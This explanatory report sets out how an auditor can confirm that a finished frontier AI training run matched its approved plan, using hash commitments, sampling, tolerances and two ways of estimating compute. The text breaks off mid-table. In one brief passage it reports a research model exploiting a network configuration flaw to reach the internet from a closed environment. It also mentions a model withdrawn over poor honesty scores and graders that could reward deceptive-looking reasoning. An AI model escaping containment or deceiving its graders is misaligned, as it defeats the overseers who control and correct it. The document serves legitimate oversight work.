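# Confirming that a completed AI training run matched its approved plan

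## What it means for a training run to match an approved plan

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. Developers make such a model in a training run, using thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to adjust the numbers inside the model, called weights, until it does well at the tasks they set. Before the run begins, the developer can write a plan for it, including the amount of computation, the data, the methods and the safeguards. A reviewer inside the company or in government can approve that plan. When the developer later reports that the run is over and followed the plan, an auditor has to check this, but by then the chips are already being used for other work.

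Large runs rarely follow a plan exactly. Chips fail, engineers restart from a saved copy, and someone finds a corrupt batch of data and removes it. An amendment is a change that the developer recorded and the reviewer approved before it took effect. A deviation is a departure that neither the plan nor an amendment allowed for. A run matches its plan when the plan and its amendments account for everything the developer did.

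### The stages of a run and what they leave behind

In pretraining, the first stage, the model starts with random weights and learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. After each batch of text, the software adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. Each adjustment is called a gradient update, and a large run consists of thousands or millions of them. The records from this stage are the data in the order it was used, the code, the settings, the cluster logs, and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at particular moments. All of these except the logs form a training transcript, which someone with enough chips can use to repeat part of the run and compare the result with the next checkpoint.

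Fine-tuning applies the same arithmetic to a much smaller set of examples, typically prompts paired with the kind of answers the developer wants. It leaves the same kinds of records, but it uses so little computation that an extra round barely changes the total. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit proposed one of the first full designs for monitoring large training runs, but he conceded that it would not cover small-scale training, including the fine-tuning of existing models.

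In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own training material. It attempts a task inside an environment, such as a simulated computer. A grader scores the attempt, called a rollout, and the software updates the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Unlike a pretraining dataset, which exists before the run starts, the model produces rollouts during the run, and they depend on the exact version of the model, environment and grader at that moment. Nobody can reconstruct the RL stage afterwards unless those versions were saved.

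These stages do not always form a single run with a clear beginning and end. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it had scored badly on tests of honesty and of staying within its instructions. The company hoped to put the same base model through further RL runs, according to the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. A plan for one of those later runs covers only the last part of the resulting model's training, so it has to name the checkpoint that run starts from. Models also contribute to one another's training when one writes training data for the next or grades its attempts.

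### Three claims

"The run kept to the plan" can mean several things, and evidence for one often doesn't support another. The accuracy claim is that the run used the declared data, code, settings and amount of computation, and produced the declared weights. The completeness claim is that the developer added nothing undeclared, such as a second round of fine-tuning on an unreported cluster. The safety claim is that the resulting model will not do serious harm.

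*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides the problem into accuracy and completeness. Accuracy means that models and their outputs were produced the way the developer says, and that the declared models, data and code have the properties the rules require. Completeness means that the developer accounts for all use of the known data centres, and that no hidden data centre or scattered collection of chips exists.

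Accuracy and completeness can fail separately. A developer might hand over a transcript that an auditor can replay without finding a fault, yet have trained the released model for another week on data that the reviewer had refused. Or it might account for every hour of every chip but misdescribe what some of those hours were for. Checking completeness still depends partly on checking accuracy, because nobody can search directly for a run that left no record. In Shavit's design, inspectors rule out forbidden runs partly by establishing which permitted runs took place and confirming that those runs account for all of the chips' capacity.

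Whether a run matched its plan is a separate question from whether the resulting model is safe. Baker and colleagues point out that even firm proof that a model took fewer than some number of operations to train does not show that the limit addressed the danger. Other industries usually argue for safety with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A run can produce a dangerous model by following a bad plan perfectly, or a harmless one despite many deviations. Matching still matters to safety because an argument made before training rests on assumptions about how the training will go. If the developer did something else, the argument is about a different model from the one produced.

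### Mistakes, carelessness and deceit

How much evidence an auditor needs depends on what sort of developer might be on the other side.

An honest developer can deviate from an approved plan by mistake. On 20 September 2026, a research model in training at OpenAI exploited a flaw in the configuration of the system that looks up internet addresses, and gained limited internet access from a network meant to be closed. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, the company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. If an approved plan had ruled out internet access, the run would have deviated from it without anyone deciding that it should. The developer's own logs are good evidence of such errors if someone reads them, because an honest developer has no wish to falsify them.

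A careless developer may keep thin or incomplete records and fail to act on warnings. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries reporting by The New York Times, describes two employees who wrote to executives that the newest models lacked proper monitoring during tests. The executives replied that testing had to proceed as fast as possible to release the models on time. An OpenAI spokesman said that the company takes such reports seriously. If the account is right, nobody forged anything, so an auditor who looked only for forged files would have missed the problem. Auditors can find evidence of carelessness in emails, gaps in the logs and conversations with staff.

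The hardest case is the covert adversary, a term that Shavit takes from cryptography. Such a developer may gain from breaking the rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant, so it prepares its records with the audit in mind. Records that it wrote alone and could have rewritten later are therefore much weaker evidence. The auditor needs evidence that the developer could not have tailored: digests fixed in advance, samples it could not predict, measurements from someone else's instruments, and people who might report cheating. A covert adversary, unlike a reckless one, can be deterred, so an audit doesn't have to make cheating impossible if it makes the risk of getting caught seem too high.

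### Checking within one country

Much of the literature on verification concerns rival states, which command hacking groups and intelligence services and can punish citizens who talk to inspectors. Baker and colleagues require their methods to work even against states determined to conceal a violation. They conclude that methods built into chips or attached to them will probably remain possible to circumvent until research and infrastructure improve substantially.

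Domestic auditors start from a better position than international ones. Shavit notes that regulators can impose civil and criminal penalties and often require firms to keep records that prove compliance, as with financial transactions. The state can also protect employees who report violations, whereas a hostile state would suppress them. Baker and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes and interviews as comparatively simple and well supported by precedent, but caution that their effect depends on how many accomplices there are, how loyal they are and how well they lie. A frontier run involves many people, which makes a conspiracy less likely, but a small fine-tuning job may involve very few.

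Baker and colleagues observe that a party that refuses to cooperate with a check can be presumed to be hiding a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, and that a rule can make refusal itself an offence. A domestic regulator can enforce such a rule through the courts. Technical evidence can therefore be weaker domestically than between states, because it has to make lying difficult and risky only for a company whose employees can be questioned under penalty, not for a government.

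### Fixing the record and sampling it

Almost every method of checking uses a hash commitment, which lets an auditor detect whether a developer has changed its records. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string called a digest. The same file always gives the same digest, and changing one character gives a completely different one. With a sound hash function, nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same digest or work out an unknown file from its digest. If the content is short enough to guess, the developer adds a random string before hashing. The developer sends the digest to the auditor on the day it makes the file and keeps the file itself secret. Months later, the developer reveals the file, and the auditor recomputes the digest and compares it with the original to check for changes.

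A developer can commit to millions of files at once with a Merkle tree. The developer hashes each file, then hashes the digests in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one digest, the root, remains. If there are a million files, anyone who holds the root can confirm that a particular file belongs to the set using about 20 further digests, without seeing the other files. A commitment fixes a file's content from a certain date, but a developer can commit to a false log, so the auditor still has to test the content.

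Testing all of it would cost too much, hence random sampling. Suppose the developer has altered a fraction *f* of the items, which may be chip logs, stretches of training or pieces of the dataset. One item drawn at random is clean with probability 1 − *f*, and *k* independent draws are all clean with probability (1 − *f*)^*k*. The chance of catching at least one alteration is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

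To have a 95% chance of catching at least one altered item, the auditor needs to sample 59 items if the developer altered 5% of them, and 598 if it altered 0.5%. The sample size *k* is about 3 divided by the altered fraction *f*. The total number of items does not enter the formula, so the auditor needs no larger a sample for ten million records than for a hundred thousand. This is why Shavit's inspectors can draw a conclusion about all of a company's chips from a random subset.

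The formula holds only under conditions that a covert adversary will try to break. The auditor must draw an unpredictable sample after the developer has committed to the records, or the developer will clean up the items it expects to show. The list must contain every item, as the completeness claim requires, because sampling declared chips cannot reveal undeclared ones. The inspection must also detect alterations in the sampled items. If it detects only half of them, the effective fraction halves and the required sample grows from 59 items to 119. Sampling is also weak against a deviation confined to one place. A single altered line in a grader may change the whole outcome of an RL stage, and files like this need to be checked by name because an auditor who draws 598 files from a million has only about one chance in 1,700 of drawing the altered one.

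The required chance of detection depends on the penalty. Suppose a violation is worth *G* to the developer if undetected and costs it *L* if detected. At a 95% chance of detection, the developer loses on average by violating the plan if *L* is more than a nineteenth of *G*. At a 50% chance, *L* must exceed *G*.

### Who approves runs today

Companies mostly approve their own work, and until recently they approved models at a certain level of capability more than plans for runs. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Most of this concerns deployment, and the framework requires safeguards during development only at the highest level, "Critical". At Google DeepMind, internal councils review a response plan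 when a model reaches an alert threshold, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison on LessWrong. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi interprets Anthropic's policy of February 2026 as giving senior executives, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust veto points on large advances in capability.

The nearest thing to plan approval came on 28 September 2026 with OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Its premise is that a developer should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier RL run. OpenAI treats full safety cases as something to build towards and admits that it cannot yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, sets out the procedure:

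1. The training team writes the safety case, which covers alignment training (how the run avoids rewarding bad behaviour), containment and live monitoring.
2. Another team member writes a dissent that looks for holes in the case and gives an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team has to reply.
3. Senior leaders review the case: the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them alone can veto the run.
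4. Internal oversight bodies, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, can read the case, and auditors get enough access to verify it.
5. If a new problem undermines the case, a fresh security hole for instance, a prepared procedure for pausing all the affected runs takes effect.

Under OpenAI's proposed training safety guidelines, the senior leaders responsible for a run answer for its safety case in their performance reviews, and a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time. A developer should also be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as in generating data or grading, and OpenAI has begun implementing the recommendations, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The recommendations include write-once storage of agents' transcripts and a rule that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning.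 The guidelines cover only RL training, not deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes; they also exclude pretraining.

This is an advance as a source of plans to audit against, because it records dated, signed assumptions before the computation happens. Its weakness is that all three veto holders work for the company whose release schedule the run serves. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and members of the technical staff, so that one level of management does not hold them all.

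Outside access is growing but remains limited. OpenAI's principles for external audits cover whether the company kept to its stated conditions at every stage, including training, which is close to the auditor's question here, according to the Russian site iXBT's *OpenAI предложила правила внешнего аудита безопасности своих моделей* (2026). In November the company signed agreements with four organisations. One of them, the evaluation group METR, will examine alignment and monitoring with a focus on OpenAI's largest RL run, and depending on the assessment the four may see checkpoints, source code and training data, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the scopes are very narrow,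 that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Another of the four, Apollo Research, will test claims such as that training gave the model no incentive to subvert its developers, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Those claims are mainly about safety, so an assessor could confirm all of them without establishing that the run matched its plan.

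OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, places the safety cases in a longer sequence, in which a model needs a safety review to move from research to internal use and another to move to public release. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models with no live internet access, which an auditor could check against network records. However, the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee, so OpenAI does not promise that either body will look at every run.

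Governments have so far intervened mainly at the point of release. In June 2026 a US executive order set up a nominally voluntary testing programme, which Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House staff member, calls licensing in all but name. The administration withdrew public access to one Anthropic model and had OpenAI restrict one of its models to a small group of companies, in both cases after training. Leaving aside audit laws, the processes that OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* maps to Californian and European law also apply to models the company has deployed and, for some risks, to models in internal use. In October US federal rules were still draft bills. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, recounts critics' objection that a draft from Anthropic would make it very hard for the executive to block development at all.

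The industry's proposals do not specify the government's role. The international standards OpenAI proposed in September are expressly not a scheme for licensing or approving models, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that by December the company was proposing that developers prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to cross a set capability threshold, without saying who would enforce this. None of these measures requires government approval before a run starts, though they do not cover all the world's laws. In 2023, Shavit listed such a requirement among the rules that monitoring could support, with approval conditional on, for example, stronger security or greater access for auditors.

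## Writing a plan that can later be checked

An auditor can confirm that a run matched its plan only if the plan's terms are measurable. An auditor can check a promise to train on 15 trillion tokens from a fixed list of sources, but almost any run would satisfy a promise to use high-quality data and train until the model performs well. Shavit writes that monitoring could establish a run's total compute, the contents of its training data, the share of steps spent on RL, and the model's scores on agreed benchmarks. A rule can also combine these properties, for example by limiting the benchmark scores of any model that has had more than a set amount of RL on writing code.

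### An example plan and five deviations

Suppose a developer plans to pretrain a dense model with 400 billion parameters (weights) on 15 trillion tokens. A dense model uses all its parameters to process every token. Training takes roughly six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, so pretraining needs 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The plan caps RL at another 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which limits the total to 4 × 10²⁵. The developer will use 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, and at 40% of their peak speed pretraining will take about 64 days. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is nearly the same size and was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,384 H100s, according to *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang.

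The run could depart from this plan in many ways, of which five will serve as test cases.

| | Deviation | Compute it adds | Term it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The developer trains on 20% more tokens, 18 trillion in all | 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Token count, pretraining ceiling, stopping rule |
| B | An undeclared source replaces 0.5% of the pretraining tokens, or 75 billion | Almost none | Data manifest |
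| C | Undeclared environments for practising cyber-attacks use 5% of the RL compute | About 2 × 10²³ FLOP | List of environments |
| D | The run starts from undeclared weights that the developer had already trained | None in this run, but at this size 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of hidden training for every trillion tokens behind those weights | Starting weights |
| E | Graders see the model's step-by-step reasoning by accident | Almost none | Grader inputs |

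Deviation A would occupy the whole cluster for about 13 extra days. Deviation C would take less than nine hours at the same speed, and the total time wouldn't rise if the developer dropped some approved environments to make room. Deviation E needs almost no extra compute but can still do damage, because the training may then reward reasoning that looks good to the grader, which makes the reasoning less useful for spotting bad behaviour.

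### How honest runs change course

In 2022 Meta published the logbook for its language model OPT-175B, where engineers recorded hardware failures, restarts and changes to the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). Marin, an open lab that publishes its code, data, experiments and mistakes as it works, has since documented larger runs in more detail. In 2025 it trained a 32-billion-parameter model, and one person kept the run going on most days, according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025).

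The first changes were due to hardware. Marin began on four groups of Google's TPU chips and dropped to three at step 18,500, when spare capacity ran short. It cut each batch from 8,192 text sequences to 7,680 to make it divisible by three, and restored the old size at step 21,010 after moving to different chips.

Next, the loss, which measures the model's prediction error, kept jumping. Marin's engineers tightened a limit on the size of updates at about step 56,400 and added a second filter at 72,200, then accidentally switched that filter off for a few thousand steps. By step 80,000 they could no longer control the jumps. They tried rebuilding the internal state of the optimiser, the software that turns errors into adjustments, and then tried replacing the optimiser, but discarded both attempts. Finally they added a step to the architecture that keeps the numbers in the model's attention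 layers within range. Rather than starting from scratch, they loaded the weights from step 80,000 into the new design.

Problems with the data led to the last set of changes. During the cooldown, the final phase in which the learning rate falls towards zero, the model scored strangely low on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The team found GSM8K's test questions in the training data. It abandoned the cooldown after 1.07 trillion tokens and restarted from step 160,000 with different mathematics data and a better shuffling method. At about step 174,000, it added another source of Python code.

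Other teams have also changed training runs partway through. The builders of Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter model, recovered from faults in brand-new chips and made six changes at once when part of the model began to fail mid-run, according to AI Council's *Model Systems*, which announces a talk on the project. Marin trained an earlier model, with 8 billion parameters, without a fixed end point. The team finished a cooldown at 4.78 trillion tokens, found it had more time, and continued to 12.75 trillion.

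### Terms and tolerances

A tolerance is the amount by which a run may differ from a term of the plan before the plan needs an amendment. The table gives possible tolerances for the example plan. The figures are illustrative and do not come from any regulation.

| Term | What the developer files before training | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Initialisation code, random seed and a digest of the resulting weights; if the run continues from a trained model, that model's digest and history | None |
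| Architecture | Digest of a machine-readable specification, including the number of parameters used per token | None |
| Token count | 15 trillion, counted in tokens and not in steps | 0.1% |
| Data manifest | Merkle root of the files the training software will read, each source's share, and the rule that sets their order | No unlisted source; each share may move by a tenth of its value |
| Compute ceilings | 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining, 4 × 10²⁴ for RL | 10% extra in pretraining for repeated and discarded work; none in RL |
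| Learning rate and similar settings | A schedule and limits on update size | Learning rate down to half the schedule; tighter limits on updates |
| RL environments and graders | Digests of each environment, its tasks and its grader; each environment's share of compute; every input a grader receives | No unlisted environment, grader or input; each share may move by a tenth |
| Stopping rule | Stop pretraining at 15 trillion tokens and RL at its compute cap | Earlier is allowed, later only within the token tolerance |

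A digest of the starting weights isn't enough on its own, because the developer can compute one for weights it has already trained. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, point out that a developer could fake a whole transcript by declaring the final weights to be the starting ones. Statistical tests for randomness in the starting weights are too loose to stop a developer from choosing a convenient starting point. An auditor who has the code and the seed can generate the starting weights independently, and if the auditor supplies the seed, the developer can't search for one that suits it. The weights' history matters just as much when a run continues from an existing model. If Marin had filed a plan at step 80,000 without saying where those weights came from, the plan would have left out 42% of the tokens behind its final 32-billion-parameter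 model (deviation D).

The number of parameters doesn't identify an architecture. Marin's change at step 80,000 didn't alter any of the model's listed dimensions. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters, like the model in the example, but uses only 13 billion of them on each token. By the six-operations estimate, the example needs about 27 times as much compute as Trinity Large, which was trained on 17 trillion tokens. A developer may want to keep such details secret from outsiders, so Peigné - Lefebvre and colleagues propose that it publish a single digest computed from the architecture specification, the dataset and the starting weights. The reviewer still has to read enough of what the digest covers to approve it.

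A limit on steps doesn't reliably limit tokens, because the batch size can change. In the 8-billion-parameter run, Marin raised the batch size from about 4 million tokens to about 17 million, so a late step used about four times as much text as an early one. The example's 0.1% tolerance allows 15 billion extra tokens, or a little under 1,000 batches of 16 million tokens, which lets the developer finish at a convenient checkpoint.

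For the data, the developer should hash the files that the cluster will read. Marin had updated its software to drop the file containing the GSM8K questions, but the cluster was still using an older copy of the dataset. A manifest of source names would not have revealed the error. The order of the data is easier to specify because Marin computes it from a short formula during training, so filing the formula and its seed determines the order of trillions of tokens.

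The pretraining ceiling needs separate counts for the compute that went into the final weights and for all the compute the developer used. Marin's final 32-billion-parameter model reflects 6.44 trillion tokens of training, but the abandoned cooldown and failed restarts used about 1.1 trillion more. That is an extra 17%, nearly the same proportion as deviation A. A developer could therefore disguise A as discarded work if the plan allowed 20% for such work and required no proof. A 10% allowance would be too small to cover A, but a developer in Marin's position would have to request more. The developer should also keep the checkpoints from each abandoned branch, so that the auditor can test whether the final weights descend from it.

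A tolerance has to be smaller than the deviation it is supposed to expose. A 1% margin on pretraining compute is 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is more than all of deviation C. A rule that 99% of the data must come from approved sources would allow twice as much unapproved data as deviation B, which uses 0.5%. That is a normal share for a legitimate source, and one dataset in Marin's pretraining mix had exactly that. The rules in the table therefore ban unlisted sources and environments outright instead of relying on someone to notice them in the totals. Separately, an auditor whose compute estimate may be wrong by 10% can't enforce a 1% limit.

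Environments and graders change more often than pretraining data because engineers keep finding bugs in them. The digest of each new version should go into the log, with the reviewer's approval if the tasks, the scoring or the grader's inputs change. The plan should use terms that an auditor can compare with the grader's code and stored inputs, such as "The grader receives the final answer and the test results", rather than terms like "The grader does not encourage deception".

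The plan also has to cover how the run will be checked. Two runs on the same data rarely end with identical weights, because of small variations in how the hardware does arithmetic. Choi and colleagues use the ratio of the gap between a re-run checkpoint and the reported one to the distance the weights moved during that part of training. The plan should state the acceptable ratio so that the two sides don't argue about it after seeing the result. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would instead make the arithmetic exactly repeatable, which reduced training speed by 1.6–8.2% when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. Either method requires the developer to keep enough checkpoints. Marin kept one for every 20,000 steps of its 8-billion-parameter run and deleted the rest. In the example, keeping a checkpoint every 1,000 steps would take about 750 terabytes for the weights alone.

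### Amendments and fresh approval

A change within a tolerance needs only a log entry. Any other change needs an amendment, as a change to a laboratory's study protocol does. Each entry should give the time and step, the plan term that changed, its old and new values, the reason, the person who ordered the change, and the digest of the last checkpoint before it. Each entry should also include the digest of the previous entry, and the developer should send the newest digest to the auditor every day. If the developer later inserts or removes an entry, the digests will no longer match.

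A change should need fresh approval if it affects something the reviewer relied on, such as new data, a new environment, a different starting checkpoint, a higher ceiling or a later stopping point. Replacing broken chips doesn't require approval, nor does restarting from a logged checkpoint with the same code and data. The developer can usually remove a corrupt file and log the removal, but should need approval to remove safety examples. The developer should always be able to pause the run without approval.

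Under these rules, Marin could have changed its batch size and tightened its update limits without approval, as long as it logged the changes. It would have needed approval for at least the new architecture, the replacement mathematics data and the late addition of Python code. The training software should log its settings automatically because people can't record a change they don't know they made, as happened when the engineers accidentally switched off the filter.

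Waiting for approval is expensive if the cluster sits idle. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that runs like Llama 3.1 405B cost $60–120 million, or about $1–2 million a day over 64 days. The reviewer could commit to answering within a day. Meanwhile, the developer could continue on a separate branch and discard it if the reviewer refused. Small changes add up, so they should count against one tolerance for the whole run, rather than one that resets after each restart.

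Researchers may not be able to specify a whole recipe months ahead. According to Marin's account of the 8-billion-parameter run, the team chose its phases as data and computing time became available, but still published a specification for each one. A regulated developer could do something similar by agreeing the total ceilings and forbidden data at the start and filing the details of each phase before it begins. The overall limits would have to be strict, because the reviewer would approve the first phase without knowing exactly what the last will contain.

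### Registering runs in advance

Marin keeps a kind of public register. It opens a numbered issue on the software site GitHub for each experiment and attaches the run's logs and conclusions. This is useful to an auditor but incomplete. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* covers only experiments with at least one run or report, and the team edits the list by hand. The owner of a GitHub project can also delete issues, so an outsider needs to hold dated digests of them. Accounts written afterwards are even weaker evidence. Marin warns that its retrospective on the 8-billion-parameter model may contain small inaccuracies because it was written after the fact.

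Marin also registers predictions. It used smaller models to forecast the final loss of a 10²³ FLOP run to within 0.2%, according to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*. In May 2026, Liang reported in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that the team had registered a loss of 2.252 for a 129-billion-parameter model and that the finished run had reached a lower loss.

A registered forecast makes it harder for a developer to claim afterwards that it expected a surprising result, but it is a poor test of whether the run followed the plan. Under the scaling formula DeepMind published with its Chinchilla model in 2022, the 3 trillion extra tokens of deviation A would lower the example's loss by only about 0.2%, which is roughly the size of the error in Marin's forecast.

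## Reconstructing the total compute of a finished run

Deviation A would barely change the example model's loss, but it would add 18% to the run's total compute, so the total is a better place to look for it. The auditor can calculate that total from the model and the amount of text it processed, or from the chips and how long they ran. Because the two methods use different records, a developer that lies about one set has to falsify the other to match.

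### Counting from the model

In a dense model, the chip multiplies each parameter by an input number and adds the product to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter for every token, and together they form the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction. In the backward pass, the software works out how the error depends on each layer's weights, which it needs for adjusting them, and on each layer's inputs, which it needs for the layer before. Each of these calculations costs about as much as the forward pass, according to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. The backward pass therefore takes four operations per parameter, which brings the total to six:

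C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here *C* is the compute in FLOP, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. Adjusting the weights adds very little compute, because the software does it only once per batch, and a batch may hold 16 million tokens. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, calls the formula a heuristic that can be inaccurate for some architectures.

A mixture-of-experts model is one such architecture. It sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, so *N* has to be the number of parameters active for each token, as Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains. Trinity Large uses 13 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, so an auditor who entered all 400 billion would overstate the compute by a factor of about 31.

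Long sequences of text also break the formula. A model's attention layers compare each token with every earlier token in the sequence, and this work grows with the length of the sequence, not with the number of parameters. Suppose a model has *L* layers of width *d* (the count of numbers that represent each token) and trains on sequences of *s* tokens. On average a token has *s*/2 tokens before it. Comparing it with them and combining the results takes about 2 × *L* × *d* × *s* operations in the forward pass, and three times that in training. Dividing by 6 × *N* gives the extra compute as a share of the simple estimate:

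extra share ≈ L × d × s / N

Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers of width 16,384, according to Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Attention adds about 4% to the model's compute on sequences of 8,192 tokens, but about 67% on sequences of 131,072.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to estimate compute for the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. They allow the simple formula for some "large" dense models, which a footnote defines as those with many more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in their context. Any modern language model passes that test, since even a context of 131,072 tokens sets the bar at only about 11,000 parameters. It is more useful to compare the sequence length, *s*, with the model's width, *d*.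 A standard dense model with *L* layers has roughly 12 × *L* × *d*² parameters, so attention's extra share of compute is *s* / (12 × *d*). That share is negligible only when the sequence is much shorter than twelve times the width, which is about 197,000 tokens for Llama 3.1 405B.

### Counting from the chips

The second estimate multiplies four numbers:

C = n × t × H × U

A run's total compute, in operations, is *n* × *t* × *H* × *U*, where *n* is the number of chips, *t* is the number of seconds each chip runs, *H* is each chip's peak rate in operations per second, and *U* is the utilisation (MFU), the share of that peak that the model's own computation uses. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for results they need before the next step, which lowers *U*. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research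 Centre, puts utilisation in language model training at 20–60%. If the number of chips changes during the run, the auditor calculates each period separately and adds the results.

A chip's peak rate depends on the number format it uses. An Nvidia H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit ones. The European Commission counts all operations equally regardless of format, so the auditor has to know which format the developer used at each stage. When a run uses several formats on the same chips, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak rate for the smallest format, which may overstate the total. That is tolerable for deciding whether a model exceeds a legal threshold, but an error of up to a factor of two would make it impossible to check the run against its plan.

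Utilisation figures can also differ in whether they count repeated work. To save memory, training software may discard intermediate results from the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. If it repeats the whole forward pass, the chips perform eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. The European Commission excludes the repeated work from its total, and so does the *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. MFU excludes it too, but some engineers quote a utilisation figure that includes it. Using that figure would make the estimate a third too high if the whole forward pass was repeated.

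An auditor who assumes a value for utilisation can badly misestimate a run's compute. In one of the European Commission's worked examples, a language model with a billion parameters used 370,000 H100-hours, which comes to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP at an assumed utilisation of 50%. By the first formula, a model of that size would need about 108 trillion tokens to use that much compute, three times the largest dataset in the other examples. Either utilisation was much lower than the Commission assumed, or the hours included other work.

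### Llama 3.1 405B by both methods

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, and few models of its size have such detailed public records. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. The first method therefore gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as Meta's own figure.

For the second method, Meta reports 30.84 million H100-hours in its Llama 3.1 model card. In its technical report, it gives utilisation as 43% on 8,192 chips, 41% on 16,384 chips, and 38% on 16,384 chips with long sequences. At 40% utilisation, the total is 30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds per hour × 989 trillion FLOP per second × 0.4 = 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 16% more than the first estimate.

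| Basis of the estimate | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Parameters and tokens | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Parameters and tokens, with attention | 4.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Chip-hours at 38% utilisation | 4.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Chip-hours at 40% utilisation | 4.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Chip-hours at 43% utilisation | 4.7 × 10²⁵ |

Attention explains part of the gap. Erben and colleagues state that about 5% of the training used sequences of 131,000 tokens, and a detailed calculation that allows for this gives 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The hardware estimate is 8% higher. The remaining difference may be due to which tokens Meta counted. Its report describes training on 15.6 trillion tokens with short sequences, "followed by" a stage with longer ones. If the 15.6 trillion excludes the longer sequences, the model-based total would be roughly 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, within 3% of the hardware estimate.

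The gap may have other explanations. The chip-hours may include time when the cluster was restarting after a failure, whereas engineers usually measure utilisation while training is under way. Meta's list of interruptions includes 148 from faulty chips and 72 from faulty chip memory. But Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures every three hours lowered Llama 3's utilisation by only about 1%. The hours may also include fine-tuning, which Erben and colleagues put at about 1% of pretraining compute, or generating candidate answers for fine-tuning. An average utilisation of 34.5% across all the hours would close the gap without any of these.

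An auditor can't tell from public documents which explanation is right. To find out, the auditor would need the developer's records of chip-hours, sequence lengths and utilisation for each stage, and a statement of whether the hours include idle time. Without these, a developer could use any of the innocent explanations to hide extra training.

The two estimates for Llama are closer than usual. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had disclosed the necessary details, and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They recommend that developers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean (the square root of the product) to decide whether a model exceeds a threshold. The mean works for sorting models into size classes, but an auditor should keep the two estimates separate, because the difference between them is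 the evidence. The study's example of an implausible mismatch, a factor of more than ten, is too large for an auditor to use as a limit, since deviation A is a factor of only 1.18.

### What belongs in the total

The two estimates can agree and still leave out work that shaped the model. Developers generate training data with other models, abandon branches and merge separately trained weights. They also use distillation, in which a new model learns to reproduce the outputs of an existing one. The rules for counting this work vary.

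| Work | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | Count it, including rejected samples, unless the data is public | Leave it out if other developers could reuse the data |
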